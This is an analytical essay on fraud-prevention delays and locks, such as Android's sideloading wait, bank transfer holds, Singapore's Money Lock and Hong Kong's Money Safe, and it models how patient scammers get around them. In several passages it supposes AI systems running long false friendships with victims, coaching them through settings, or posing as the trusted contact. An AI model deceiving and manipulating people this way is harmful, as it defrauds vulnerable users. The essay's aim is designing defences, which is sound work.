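Google began rolling out the procedure in August 2026. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the requirement for verified developers took effect on 30 September in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It applies to seven app stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, on certified devices running Android 7 or later.

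So far, the wait doesn't cover the kind of attack Google designed it to stop. Google says the requirement doesn't yet apply to apps from other stores or apps that users download directly, and a caller who sends his victim a link to a malicious app is unlikely to be using one of the seven stores. Google had planned to cover all apps in the four countries from 30 September, but on 29 September Forsythe added a note clarifying that only participating stores were included.

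The worldwide rollout begins in January 2027. Google says the protections will expand to all installation sources "over several months" (quoted in Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*), so nobody will be able to measure the wait's effect on phone scams until well into 2027.

Even then, the wait won't cover every way to install an app. The main exception is the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), which lets a computer install apps on a connected phone. Google exempts it so that developers can test their work. The Android Authority columnist thinks a scammer could never talk someone's grandmother through using it. That is probably right for most phone scams, because the victim would need a computer and a lot of patience. But ClickFix spread by getting people to run commands they didn't understand, and an AI system could answer a confused victim's questions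 for as long as she kept asking. The exemption looks like a small risk today, but Google should monitor it.

Google also exempts apps that an organisation distributes through its own store to phones it manages. Students and hobbyists can open a limited account without showing a government ID. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that Google has raised the number of devices these account holders can share apps with from 20 to 50. The cap makes the accounts a poor way to spread malware widely, but it does less to stop someone targeting a single victim.

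Few honest users should need the procedure. Google says registered apps make up more than 99% of Android installs. The share of people who want at least one unregistered app could be higher than 1%, but it is probably still small, so a request to start the procedure could be a useful warning. But nobody else learns that Maureen has started Google's procedure unless she tells them.

### A transfer limit, a stolen phone and a bad night's gambling

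In July 2026 Vietnam's central bank ordered banks to offer customers a delay on large online transfers. Each customer can choose a threshold and a waiting time of at least 24 hours, Viet Nam News reports. The wait applies to a domestic transfer at or above the threshold if the receiving account hasn't had a transfer that large from the customer in the past 12 months. If the customer chooses nothing, the bank uses a threshold of 400 million dong (about $15,200) and a wait of at least 24 hours. Banks have to prepare plans to offer the service by 1 March 2027.

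This rule delays payments, like Maureen's hold, and its strength depends on how fast a customer can change the threshold. In an interview published by the State Bank of Vietnam, Phạm Anh Tuấn, the head of its payments department, says customers can adjust the threshold or decline the service, but he doesn't mention a wait for either. If a higher threshold takes effect immediately, a caller can have his victim raise it and send the money in the same conversation, so the 24-hour delay protects people only if their attackers don't think of this. Banks are drawing up their own plans, so some may delay changes to the threshold while others don't. The threshold also applies to each transaction separately, so several smaller transfers could avoid the 24-hour wait.

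Apple's Stolen Device Protection uses a delay against thieves who watch someone type her passcode and then take her iPhone. When the phone is away from familiar places such as home or work, certain actions, such as changing the Apple account password or turning off the protection itself, require a face or fingerprint check, an hour's wait and a second check. The thief fails the first check, and the hour gives the owner time to report the theft.

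A persuaded owner passes both checks, so the one-hour delay is the only obstacle left for the caller. By default, the delay doesn't apply when she is at home, although she can choose to require it everywhere. A familiar location is good evidence that a thief doesn't have the phone, but it doesn't show whether a scammer is on the line.

In gambling, a delay can help even when there is no attacker. Online gambling operators in Great Britain must let customers set limits on their deposits. A customer can lower her limit without a cooling-off period, but to raise it she must wait 24 hours and then confirm that she still wants the increase. The pressure to raise it usually comes from her own wish to win back money she has just lost.

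| Measure | What has to wait | Minimum wait | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android's advanced flow | Permission to install unverified apps | 24 hours | User must return and confirm |
| DBS | New payees, higher limits, new contact details | 12 hours | Change takes effect |
| Vietnam's transfer rule | Large transfers to some payees | 24 hours | Money is sent |
| Apple's Stolen Device Protection | Certain security changes away from familiar places | 1 hour | User must pass a second check |
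| British gambling limits | Higher deposit limits | 24 hours | Customer must confirm |

### Does urgency fade?

Tuấn gives two reasons why a wait should stop fraud. It breaks the victim's manipulated state of mind, so she can reconsider calmly, and it gives her time to talk to relatives or contact her bank. The first effect depends on her coming to doubt the story herself. The second can stop the fraud even if she never does, as long as someone else hears about the request and intervenes.

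The idea that urgency fades has a basis in research on "hot" states, which involve strong feelings such as fear, anger or excitement, and "cold" states, which are calm. The economist George Loewenstein argued that people in one state are bad at predicting what they will want in the other, and called this the hot–cold empathy gap. If he is right, Maureen will underestimate on a calm Sunday how readily she would obey a frightening caller, and during the call she will not foresee how different the caller's demand will look the next day. This is a good reason to set up a delay beforehand, because she is least likely to ask for one during the call, when she needs it.

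Experiments suggest that even a short wait can change a decision. In *Let me sleep on it* (2011), Grimm and Mengel used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Players often reject low offers, apparently out of anger. Players who had to wait about ten minutes before answering accepted low offers much more often.

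This supports the general idea, but nobody in the game was trying to keep the players angry. A scammer can ring Maureen every hour to renew her fear, or tell her that the delay proves how serious the problem is. A wait works best when it also interrupts the attacker's contact with the victim for a while, as Android's restart is meant to do.

A delay may also achieve little if the victim has to act to stop the change. American law gives buyers three business days to cancel many doorstep sales. When the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed sellers about such rights in 2014, they generally reported that few customers used them. Many of the customers who didn't cancel were presumably happy with what they had bought. Still, the low use of these rights is a reason to prefer the Android and gambling designs, where the change lapses unless the user confirms it, to the DBS design, where it goes ahead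 unless the user cancels.

### How soon do victims pay?

A delay can interrupt a scam only if the scam moves quickly, and many do. PYMNTS's *53% of Scam Victims Recover Money When They Tell Their Bank* describes a survey of 15,110 American consumers that the payments company Block commissioned. About 19% of them, roughly 2,900 people, had experienced a scam in the past five years. Nearly two-thirds of the victims made payments within 24 hours.

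A 24-hour wait would at least have disrupted the timing of most of the scams that people in the survey experienced, but it would not necessarily have stopped two-thirds of them. The survey measured how fast victims paid when little stood in their way. Some victims would still have believed the story a day later, and some scammers would have slowed down if they had to. The two-thirds figure also counts victims, not money, so a romance scam that takes someone's life savings over six months counts the same as a fake parking fine.

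A better guide would be how soon victims realise what has happened. Suppose that half of them realise, or hear it from someone else, within a day of making a request, and that half of the remainder do so on each following day. A wait of *W* days then stops a share of the attacks equal to

1 − 2^(−*W*/*h*),

where *h* is the time it takes for half of the victims to realise, in this case one day. An hour's wait would stop about 3% of attacks, 12 hours 29%, 24 hours 50% and 48 hours 75%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the first day of a delay is worth more than the second, and why an hour is probably too short for a persuaded user. They also show how quickly the benefit disappears against an attacker who can wait. If it takes 60 days for half of the victims to realise, a 24-hour wait stops only about 1% of attacks.

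### Do other people use the time?

The Block survey also has some bearing on the second reason for a delay. Of the victims who reported the scam to their bank or other financial institution, 53% recovered most or all of their money, compared with 12% of those who didn't. Reporting probably helps, but the comparison exaggerates how much, because people are more likely to report a loss they have some hope of recovering. These victims were also trying to get back money that had already gone, whereas if the bank hears of the scam during a delay, the money is still in the account.

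Of the victims surveyed, 77% told their financial institution, so most realised at some point that something was wrong and were willing to talk about it. It is unknown whether they would have done so within 12 or 24 hours.

Delays also differ in whether they involve anyone else. The Vietnamese rule requires banks to verify the customer's information while a transfer is on hold, and to help her cancel if she suspects fraud. Android relies on the user to ask for advice herself. If nobody contacts Maureen during a 24-hour delay, it might pass without anything happening, particularly if the caller has told her to keep the matter secret. A delay that starts with a call from her bank gives her at least one chance to hear another view.

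### Waits introduced without a test

Google, DBS and the State Bank of Vietnam have explained why their delays should work, but none supported its explanation with a trial or a before-and-after comparison. Forsythe's strongest statistic is that Google found over 90 times more malware from sources outside Google Play than on it. This is a reason to be careful with such apps, but it doesn't show whether a one-day wait keeps people from installing them. Tuấn points to similar measures in India, Britain, Australia, Singapore and Taiwan, which shows that delays are popular with regulators but doesn't show that they reduce fraud.

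Singapore's national figures are too broad to show whether DBS's wait helped its customers. Total losses barely changed in the half-year when the wait began, but they include losses by customers of banks that already had such waits, so DBS customers could easily have benefited substantially without the total changing much.

Singapore's banks have, however, accidentally created the conditions for a better test. DBS began delaying new payees and higher limits in March 2026, and Standard Chartered did so in September. A regulator with data from both banks could compare how their customers' losses changed in the six months between. It would have to check that losses at the two banks had followed similar trends before March. It would also have to check whether scammers had switched from targeting DBS customers to targeting Standard Chartered customers, since this would make the wait look more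 effective than it was. The regulator should separate payments that customers made themselves from account takeovers, because the wait may work better against thieves than against persuasion.

Providers could learn something sooner from their own records. DBS can count how many pending changes its customers cancel, and Google could count how many people start the advanced flow and never come back to finish it. Some of them will be users who weren't being scammed but gave up or no longer needed the change, so the provider would have to ask a sample of them why they stopped. If hardly anyone cancels or drops out, the delay is probably changing few minds, though it may still discourage scammers from trying.

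## What is a delay worth against an attacker who can wait?

A one-day wait works best against a caller whose story is no longer convincing the next day. Its value against a man who has been Maureen's friend for four months depends on how quickly people come to doubt a long deception and on when he has to start the wait.

### How long does belief last?

Suppose that deceived people come to doubt the story at a constant rate of *h* per day. The share who still believe it after *T* days is then

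e^(−*hT*).

This is the curve from the previous section, but *h* is now a daily rate. A panic-based call might have an *h* of 0.7, which leaves about half of the victims deceived after a day, as in the earlier example. A long false friendship might have an *h* of 0.02, which leaves 98% deceived after a day and about half after 35 days. Both rates are illustrative.

Figures from TSB, a British bank, suggest that 0.02 is about right or a little high. TSB's *Money sent to romance scammers jumps 37 percent in a year* (2026) reports that victims of romance fraud made payments over an average of 95 days. Other TSB analyses put the average at 62 days and at 53 days (*Romance scammers break over 60 hearts and wallets every week*). If every fraud ended because the victim came to doubt it, and the chance of this was the same every day, *h* would be one divided by the average duration in days, or between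 0.01 and 0.02.

The true rate could be lower, because TSB starts counting at the first payment and leaves out the courtship before it. Also, not every fraud ends because the victim begins to doubt it. Cryptocurrency investment fraud continues until the victim "runs out of money or discovers the fraud", according to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results of U.S. & private industry ‘Disruption Week’*, and TSB's figures include cases that the bank itself blocked. But the rate could also be higher, because the figures leave out people who became suspicious before trying to pay, and a few very long cases raise the average, such as that of a TSB customer who made almost 50 payments over 42 months.

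Attackers also differ in how long they wait before asking for money. In a survey reported in *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*, seven victims said the scammer spent one or two weeks building trust, five said three or four weeks, two said one to three months, and five said more than three months. The sample is tiny, and everyone in it was under 45. Cloaked's *The Anatomy of a Romance Scam* (2026), a company's survey of more than 1,000 Americans whom romance scammers had targeted, found an average of only 11 days between first contact and a request for money. Many romance scammers therefore ask for money sooner than their reputation suggests, though Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Romance scams surged again last year* (2026) warns that some wait months.

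A constant rate is a simplification, because some people become suspicious much sooner than others. In the "friendship fraud" cases that TSB (2026) describes, victims commonly made one payment, but one customer made 60 over four years. Suppose that half of the victims become suspicious at a rate of 0.1 a day and the other half at 0.005. A 30-day wait would stop 55% of the attacks, but a second 30 days would stop only another 8%, because nearly everyone who still believed the story would be in the slower half.

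The model also assumes that a victim who doubts the story stops paying, which isn't always true. In another of TSB's cases, the scammer threatened to end the friendship unless a customer in their seventies sent gift cards and payments. A lonely person might pay to keep the conversation going even while suspecting it was a scam.

### Asking early

A patient attacker can start early enough that the delay doesn't hold him up. He asks Maureen to loosen the setting weeks before he needs it, for a reason unrelated to money, such as an app for sharing photographs. She requests the change, 24 hours pass and nothing bad happens. By the time he mentions money, the protection has been off for a month.

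In early unlocking, the attacker asks for the change *A* days before he needs it. If the wait lasts *W* days, it postpones his fraud by *W* − *A* days, or not at all if *A* is larger. In the survival model, *T* is then zero, and the wait stops nobody, however quickly people come to doubt.

Early unlocking also makes the request to loosen a setting look less suspicious. If the guardian's provider rings Maureen to ask about the change, she will talk about photographs and believe what she says. But the attacker takes a risk by asking early, because she trusts him less in the third week than she will in the twelfth.

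Maureen's payment hold has a similar gap. It covers only payments to new payees, so if she sends the attacker £5 in the third week, he is no longer a new payee when he asks for £5,000. Investment fraudsters already have another reason to start small. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* describes how victims can withdraw some early profit, which makes the platform look genuine. Vietnam's rule for large transfers mostly avoids this gap, because it exempts an account only if the customer has already sent that account an equally large sum.

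Permissions that never expire, such as Android's option to allow unverified apps indefinitely, make early unlocking easier because the attacker doesn't have to plan when to use them. Forsythe justifies Android's one-day wait by saying that scammers "rely on manufactured urgency", but an attacker who asks calmly a month ahead doesn't rely on urgency.

A theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Drift in April 2026 shows how valuable an early approval can be to an attacker. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the attackers began meeting Drift's staff in person in autumn 2025. Drift identified them as a North Korean group. They posed as a trading firm, joined working sessions and deposited more than $1 million of their own. Drift needed two of the five members of its security council to approve important changes. The attackers got two members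 to sign transactions that handed over control of the exchange, and the members apparently didn't realise what they were signing.

Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026) reports that the council members approved the transactions weeks before the attackers used them. Such transactions normally expire after about 90 seconds, but these used a feature that kept them valid indefinitely. Once the attackers used them, they took about $285 million within minutes. They had also run malicious code on staff devices, so persuasion was only part of the attack.

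Crowell & Moring recommend a delay of 24 to 72 hours between approval and execution. If the delay had started when the council members signed, even 72 hours would have ended weeks before the theft. The delay has to start when somebody tries to use the approval, and the people who could stop the transaction have to know it has started.

### Six repairs, tested on one friendship

Suppose a false friend wants a large payment from Maureen on day 90 and gets her to loosen the setting that would block it on day 60. Her *h* is 0.02. The table shows the share of otherwise successful attacks that each repair would stop. The inputs are invented, including *g*, the rate at which other people discover the fraud and stop it.

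| Repair | What changes in the model | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None (one-day wait on day 60) | *T* is zero on day 90 | 0% |
| Permission lapses after 7 days | *A* can't be more than about 8 days | 0% if he times it well |
| Fresh one-day wait for the payment | *T* is 1 day | 2% |
| Seven-day wait because the payment is large | *T* is 7 days | 13% |
| Fresh one-day wait, with notice to a relative | *T* is 1 day and *g* adds 0.7 to *h* | 51% |
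| Monthly check-ins at random times | *h* rises by 0.0033 for all 90 days | 26% |
| Seven days without contact before the payment | *T* is 7 days and *h* rises to 0.1 | 50% |

A permission that lapses limits how early the attacker can ask, but doesn't make him wait. He can ask on day 82 instead of day 60, and an AI system could easily track the right date for each of a thousand victims. A lapse is still useful, because it brings the request and the payment close enough for a bank to connect them. Honest users have to ask again if they still need the permission after it lapses, which could mean repeating a one-day wait every week. Longer-lasting permissions would be reasonable for low-risk changes.

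Requiring a fresh wait for each high-stakes use prevents early unlocking, because the wait starts when Maureen orders the payment. But as before, only about 2% of victims will come to doubt the attacker in a day. He can ask for the money a day sooner and describe the wait as routine. TSB's victims made their payments nine or ten days apart on average, so a one-day hold on each would hardly have changed the pattern. Honest users have to wait a day for every payment the rule covers, including those to people they have known for years.

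Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026) has planned for attackers who wait out a hold. In August 2026 it asked all cryptocurrency exchanges to restrict withdrawals for a period after a customer deposits money or buys cryptocurrency, and to limit withdrawals sent to newly registered destinations. It also asked them to question customers who make large or frequent withdrawals soon after a restriction ends or a limit goes up. The questioning should help against attackers who act as soon as a hold ends, but a more patient attacker could register a destination and wait longer before using it.

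Delays that grow with the stakes make *T* longer when there is more to lose. An attacker's obvious response is to split the money into smaller payments, as romance fraudsters already do. The averages in TSB's cases imply about £680 a payment. A guardian would therefore have to add up what Maureen sends to all her recent payees over several months, not just one.

A longer wait is hard on someone who suddenly needs to pay for surgery, but people often know about their largest payments, such as a house deposit, weeks ahead. They could start the wait early by submitting a request, which must name the amount and the recipient. This wouldn't give attackers a way around the delay, because a false friend could start the wait early only by telling Maureen early that he wanted £20,000.

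Notifying a third person has a large effect in the example because it doesn't depend on Maureen's own doubts. With a *g* of 0.7, her daughter would have about an even chance of discovering and stopping the fraud within a day, though a real daughter might do better or much worse.

Some evidence suggests that a warning from outside can end a long fraud. In Operation Level Up, FBI agents look for and contact people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment fraud. Orrick (2025), summarising a Justice Department report, says that agents had notified 6,475 victims by the end of June and that 77% of them didn't know they were being scammed. The department estimated savings of nearly $401 million, or about $62,000 a victim. Texas Border Business describes a man who was about to invest another $1 million and a woman who planned to sell her home to invest $500,000. Neither invested more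 after the FBI contacted them.

These cases are the FBI's own examples, and the savings depend on guesses about what victims would have paid. The 77% probably overstates how many victims in general have no doubts, because agents have more chances to find a fraud that lasts a year than one that lasts a week. The figure still fits a low *h*. If most victims had already been suspicious, they would have learned little from a call.

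Maureen may find her daughter easier to dismiss than the FBI. Scammers also prepare for relatives. In *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*, 210 victims described scammers who discouraged them from talking to others about the relationship or the money. A patient AI could get Maureen to give her daughter an innocent explanation weeks before the notice arrived, or try to become the trusted contact itself. Changing the trusted contact, like changing a phone number, should count as loosening, and the old contact should be told.

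Maureen loses some privacy, and how much depends on what the notice contains. Singapore's Central Provident Fund, the national retirement savings scheme, has let members name up to two trusted contacts since February 2026. According to the Singapore Police Force, these contacts receive copies of important transaction notices but can't see the account details or make transactions.

Check-ins cover the whole friendship instead of the wait at the end. The example assumes one check-in a month on average, each with a one-in-ten chance of exposing the fraud. Each check-in is weak, but together they stop twice as many attacks as a seven-day wait, because the attacker has to get past them for 90 days. He faces more of them if he spends longer building trust.

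The timing should be hard to predict. If the guardian always asks on the first Sunday of the month, the attacker can prepare Maureen on Saturday or make his request on Monday. Game theorists have studied a similar problem in FlipIt, a game in which two players compete for control of a resource and don't immediately see each other's moves. According to *QFlip* (2019), earlier work on the game found an adaptive strategy that is dominant against both regular and exponentially distributed random schedules, so random timing alone isn't enough against an opponent who adapts. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) finds that regular defence can be a best response in a model where the attacker sees all the defender's moves and both have limited resources.

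Neither model includes a person whom the attacker can coach. For Maureen, the main advantage of a random check-in is that she might answer before asking her friend what to say. An AI attacker would reduce that advantage by being available at any hour, or by telling her in advance that the questions are a formality. Honest users would have to put up with occasional questions about their new friends. If the questions came weekly, most people would probably stop reading them.

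A period without contact is meant to raise *h* itself, since the attacker can't answer doubts or renew the pressure. No measurement supports the rise from 0.02 to 0.1 in the table. Silence may achieve much less, because romance fraudsters already use stories that explain long absences, and a victim who expects her boyfriend to be out of reach for a week may miss him without starting to doubt him. In TSB's cases, 43% of the fraudsters claimed to live abroad, 18% to be in the army and 10% to work on an oil rig.

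A guardian can also enforce the silence only on the channels it covers. An AI system could come back through another app, or send a second character to vouch for the first. The rule would be unpleasant for honest users too. If Maureen wanted to lend money to a real friend, she couldn't talk to him for a week. The rule seems worth considering only for sums whose loss would ruin her.

### Does waiting still cost the attacker anything?

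A defender of delays could reply that giving victims time to doubt is only part of the benefit. A delay also makes the attacker spend more time and effort on each victim, and it gives banks, platforms and police time to find the attacker.

The expense matters little if software does the talking. At the earlier estimate, daily calls during a 35-day wait would cost less than $14, compared with an average loss of £7,500 in TSB's cases. The attacker would lose far more because half of his victims would come to doubt him during the wait. Current AI systems may not be able to keep a false friendship going for months, and Gressel and colleagues say their seven-day experiment can't show this. But they point out that scam companies mainly need enough trust to hand the victim over to senior staff, which may take much less time.

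A delay is worth more when it gives banks and police time to act. South Korean cryptocurrency exchanges had been delaying withdrawals since 2019, partly to stop phone scammers from converting stolen money into cryptocurrency and immediately withdrawing it. Three of them later suspended the delay, in part to spare users the inconvenience. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb and Other Exchanges Resume Withdrawal Delay System* reports that payment suspensions linked to phone fraud rose from 13 to 402 a month at Bithumb and from 3 to 83 at Coinone. Korbit, which had had none, recorded 29. The exchanges then agreed to bring the delay back.

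This before-and-after comparison is striking, but it overstates the national benefit, because scammers probably moved to these exchanges from others that had kept the delay. It also concerns attackers who wanted to move stolen money quickly. The victims had already paid, so the delay can't have worked by changing their minds.

Authorities can use a delay only if they have something to investigate. A held payment gives the bank an account number to compare with reports from other customers, while a request to install a photo app gives them very little. An AI attacker could try to avoid such reports by running a thousand friendships for months and then asking everyone for money on the same day, so that no victim complains before the others have paid.

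A fresh wait is surprisingly effective against this. Suppose that *n* victims have payments waiting to go to the same account, and that the bank freezes it as soon as one of them realises and reports the fraud. If they come to doubt independently, the chance that at least one does so during a wait of *T* days is

1 − e^(−*nhT*).

With an *h* of 0.02 and a one-day wait, the chance of exposing the fraud is 2% for one victim, 50% for 35 victims and 86% for 100. Making 35 people wait one day is as likely to expose the fraud as making one person wait 35 days. Some victims will realise they are being defrauded but say nothing, or report it too late. If only half report in time, it takes 70 victims instead of 35 to reach an even chance.

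The attacker can respond by telling each victim to pay into a different account. To get those accounts, he still has to recruit money mules or open accounts under false identities, and the authorities look for both. In 2025 Singapore's government technology agency helped close more than 4,600 fraudulently created financial accounts, and police disrupted more than 105,000 mobile lines linked to scams. A delay on bank payments could therefore remain useful as long as receiving accounts are hard to obtain, even against an AI that can talk indefinitely at almost no cost.

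Cryptocurrency is a harder case because a new address costs almost nothing. So far, attackers don't seem to have consistently given each victim a separate one. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* found that two of the 1,583 active addresses that victims reported had received 68% of the money, though it warns that some of that money may have had nothing to do with scams. An attacker who expected exchanges to compare addresses could easily stop reusing them. Delaying the earlier transfer from the victim's bank to the exchange would then be more useful, but that payment goes to an account in her own name, so other victims' reports won't identify it.

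## Can a setting be locked so that persuading the user is not enough?

A wait does little against a false friend because it relies mostly on Maureen coming to doubt him. With a lock, an attacker who has completely convinced her still has to get past the key holder, which may be a clock, the state of her phone, a place she has to visit or another person.

### Clocks

In the 1870s, American bank robbers found it easier to threaten a cashier than to break into a vault. In January 1876, masked men in Northampton, Massachusetts, held a cashier's household overnight until he gave them the combination. They took more than $1 million in cash and securities.

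James Sargent, a lock maker from Rochester, New York, was already selling a remedy, the time lock, and had fitted one at a bank in Illinois in 1874. In the evening, staff wound a clockwork movement inside the vault door for a set number of hours, and the bolts stayed shut until those hours had passed. Even the right combination didn't work before then, so there was no point in forcing anyone to reveal it. These locks usually had two or more movements, so that one broken clock wouldn't shut a bank out of its own vault. Many banks bought them after robberies like the one in Northampton, but there seem to be no reliable figures for how much such robberies fell.

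Some American pharmacies keep opioids in safes that open only several minutes after an employee enters the code, so a robber has to wait in the shop or leave without the drugs. CVS, a large pharmacy chain, installed these safes in its Indianapolis stores in 2015 and reported that robberies there fell by 70%. That figure is the company's own, and CVS started in Indianapolis because robberies were common there, so they might have fallen somewhat anyway.

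A pharmacy safe works like a cooling-off delay, because the wait starts when someone asks, whereas a vault opens at a set hour. Maureen's guardian could copy the vault by accepting requests to loosen settings only between 10 a.m. and noon on Saturdays. A caller who rang at a random time would then have about a 1% chance (two hours out of 168) of finding the settings open, and her daughter could arrange to be there on Saturdays. Persuasion couldn't change the hours, but a false friend would ask on a Saturday, when the settings can be loosened even if the user has been deceived.

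### The state of the phone

Android can block three risky changes during phone calls. Android Authority's *Here's how Google Play Protect's latest anti-scam measure works (APK teardown)* (2024) describes the first version, which Google released in Singapore before other countries. During a voice call, it greyed out the switch that turns off Play Protect. In May 2025 Google announced the other two blocks, on accessibility access and first-time installs from outside its store. According to Kleidermacher, the Play Protect block works on Android 6 and later, but the other two need Android 16, so phones running Android 6 to 15 get only the first.

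Here the phone stops the user from turning off the malware scanner during a call with a stranger. The phone can detect such a call by itself and doesn't have to judge whether the caller is honest. Honest users lose very little, because hardly anyone needs to turn off a malware scanner while talking to a stranger.

Blocking the change during a phone call stops the attacker from coaching Maureen through it. He can tell her to hang up and do it alone, but she then has to find the setting and get past any warnings without him. The lock is weak if she is determined to make the change, because she can end the block by ending the call.

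An attacker could also ask Maureen to save his number first, since the blocks don't apply to calls with contacts. A guardian could prevent this by treating new contacts as strangers for their first few weeks. It could also keep the block on for an hour after a call, or check for other conditions, such as screen sharing or a burst of messages from someone new. Each added condition would stop more attacks but delay more honest requests, and none would help if the attacker rang her landline.

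Google doesn't seem to have published results for the three blocks, but it has made a claim about a related warning. When someone opens a participating financial app while sharing their screen with an unknown caller, the warning appears and they have to wait 30 seconds before continuing. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* says the British pilot helped "thousands of users" end calls that could have cost them a lot of money. Google has since extended the warning to most major British banks and started pilots in Brazil, India and the United States. The claim is encouraging, but Google doesn't say how many people saw the warning and carried on, or how many of the calls that ended were scams.

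### A cash machine or a branch

Singapore's banks began offering Money Lock in November 2023. A customer can lock part of her savings in a few taps, but most banks require her to unlock it in person. Mothership (2023) reports that UOB said its version would protect customers from reacting impulsively to scammers' demands. The Singapore Police Force describes a narrower purpose of limiting losses if someone else gets into a customer's online banking. Money Lock should do this well, because a thief who has only a customer's password can't use her bank card or visit her branch. Protecting her is harder if she goes to unlock the money herself, and victims make the transfers in about four out of five scams.

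The banks differ in how easily customers can unlock their money. DBS customers can do it at more than 1,200 cash machines with a bank card and the account number. UOB customers can do it instantly at any of the bank's machines in Singapore. OCBC customers can unlock a time deposit at certain machines with a card and PIN, or at any branch. Trust Bank, a digital bank, lets customers unlock their savings in its app, which it calls less "cumbersome" than a trip to a branch or cash machine, according to The Edge Singapore. The strictest option is UOB's LockAway account, which locks all the money in it by default and allows withdrawals only in person at a branch.

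A lock that opens in an app adds little protection against persuasion, because Maureen could unlock her savings while the caller waited on the line. Having to go to a cash machine to unlock them would give her some time to think, but nobody there would ask why she wants the money. Scammers posing as Singapore officials already get victims to deposit cash at these machines, and a victim who agrees to that would probably agree to unlock her savings there. Other victims hand over their card and PIN, which may let the scammer open the lock himself.

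Unlocking has also become easier at DBS. Seedly's *Money Lock Singapore Comparison (2024)* listed the bank's 87 branches as the only places where customers could do it. The change is convenient for customers, but it also makes unlocking easier for those following a scammer's instructions. Banks compete on convenience, so others will probably make similar changes.

Hong Kong's Money Safe adds a face-to-face check before protected money is released. According to HKMA's *Money Safe*, customers choose how much to protect and can set it up at a branch, on the bank's website or in its app. Protected money can't leave the account for any purpose, including loan repayments and bank fees. The check is meant to make the customer consider whether someone is deceiving her, and the bank has to deal with her request to release the money within three working days.

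RTHK's *HK retail banks to launch Money Safe to prevent fraud* (2025) reports that digital banks carry out the check at their offices. If a customer's answers seem odd, staff can offer to contact her family or the police. But Alan Au, an HKMA official, said customers are free to cancel the service after confirming with staff. The check therefore seems to let staff try to change her mind, but not refuse her request.

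| Lock | Where the customer unlocks it | Does anyone question her? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Bank | In the app | No requirement described |
| DBS and UOB Money Lock | Cash machine | No, at a cash machine |
| OCBC time deposit | Cash machine or branch | No, at a cash machine |
| UOB LockAway | Branch | She has to deal with staff |
| Hong Kong's Money Safe | Bank branch or office | Yes, in a face-to-face anti-scam check |

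For Maureen's long-term savings, Money Safe is probably the best of these designs, because the person who hears her story has never spoken to the attacker. Her guardian's settings are harder to lock this way, because a software company usually has no branches. The company could pay a bank or post office to do the check. A cheaper option would be a small physical security key, kept at her daughter's house, that Maureen must plug in to loosen a setting. She would have to travel to get it, and probably explain why.

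### S$49 billion locked, and no measured effect

Money Lock has quickly become popular. Singapore Business Review's *WHY SINGAPOREANS ARE OKAY WITH LOCKING AWAY OVER 4B OF THEIR MONEY* gives the figure for early 2024, and Fintech News Singapore (2025) gives the one for June 2025. The police published the other two figures.

| Date | Users | Amount locked |
|---|---|---|
| Three months after launch | 38,000 accounts | S$3.2 billion |
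| June 2025 | More than 370,000 customers | More than S$30 billion |
| 31 December 2025 | At least 479,000 customers | Close to S$44 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | About 589,000 customers | Close to S$49 billion |

The average customer has locked about S$83,000, but the total locked grew by only about S$5 billion in the first half of 2026, or roughly S$45,000 for each additional customer. Newer customers may have less to protect, or some earlier customers may have unlocked part of their savings.

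Money Safe is much smaller. RTHK reports that by mid-December 2025, shortly before the full launch, just over 3,200 customers had protected HK$1.6 billion, an average of about HK$500,000 each. About three-quarters of them were aged 25 to 59. The HKMA's deputy chief executive, Arthur Yuen, hoped more people over 60 would join, because scammers often target them.

None of these sources measures how much money the locks have saved. The Singapore Police Force says that interventions by police and their partners averted at least S$348 million in losses in 2025, but it credits text-message alerts, contact with potential victims and cryptocurrency tracing, and attributes none of the total to Money Lock. UOB's scam losses fell by more than half in 2025, but the bank credits better transaction monitoring, controls at key risk points and cooperation with the authorities.

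A bank could test whether Money Lock reduces losses by using the invitations it already sends to encourage customers to use it. It could send them to a random half of its customers this year and the rest next year, then compare losses between the two halves. Simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because cautious people are more likely to lock their savings. The difference between the two halves would be small if few people responded to the invitations, so the study would need a large bank or several banks together.

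Banks could also run a simpler check by counting how many scam victims unlocked money in the week before they lost it. If many did, the lock is failing against persuasion even if it works against thieves.

### Another person

A second decision protects easily persuaded people much better if someone else makes it. In the invented population from earlier, an attacker who had to persuade the same person twice still succeeded with 81% of the easily persuaded. Suppose another person, chosen at random from that population, decides whether to remove the hold. The attacker has an 18% chance of persuading her, so he succeeds with about 16% of easily persuaded users (0.9 × 0.18).

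| Who decides about the hold | Attacker's success with the easily persuaded | With everyone else | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no hold) | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| The user | 81% | 1% | 9% |
| Another person, chosen at random | 16% | 2% | 3% |

The gain is greatest for people whom a removable hold hardly helps. Careful users do slightly worse than if they decided for themselves, because the average key holder is easier to persuade than they are. Maureen's choice of key holder matters because a careful one, whom the attacker could persuade only 10% of the time, would cut his success rate with easily persuaded users to 9%.

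These figures assume that the two people decide independently. Maureen's daughter may give a very different answer from her mother, but a husband who has also spent four months chatting with the false friend may trust him as much as Maureen does. A friend Maureen met online last month is an even worse choice, because he may be the attacker.

Only some trusted contacts can overrule the user. A caregiver controls the contact list on a RAZ phone, but a trusted contact named by a member of Singapore's retirement fund can't stop a withdrawal.

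A lock on a shared account protects better against persuasion if both holders must agree to remove it than if either can remove it alone. According to *Lock your money so scammers can't steal it*, from the DBS brand POSB, any one holder of a "joint-alternate" account can unlock its money instantly. A second holder therefore gives the attacker another person to try. If each holder would agree 18% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.82², or about 33%. If both had to agree, it would be about 3%. POSB doesn't offer its lock on "joint-all" accounts, where the holders must act together, because it considers them already protected against digital transactions.

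The same applies to Maureen's guardian. Maureen is safer if her daughter must approve a change, but if her daughter can also make the change alone, the arrangement is more convenient and protects Maureen less than before.

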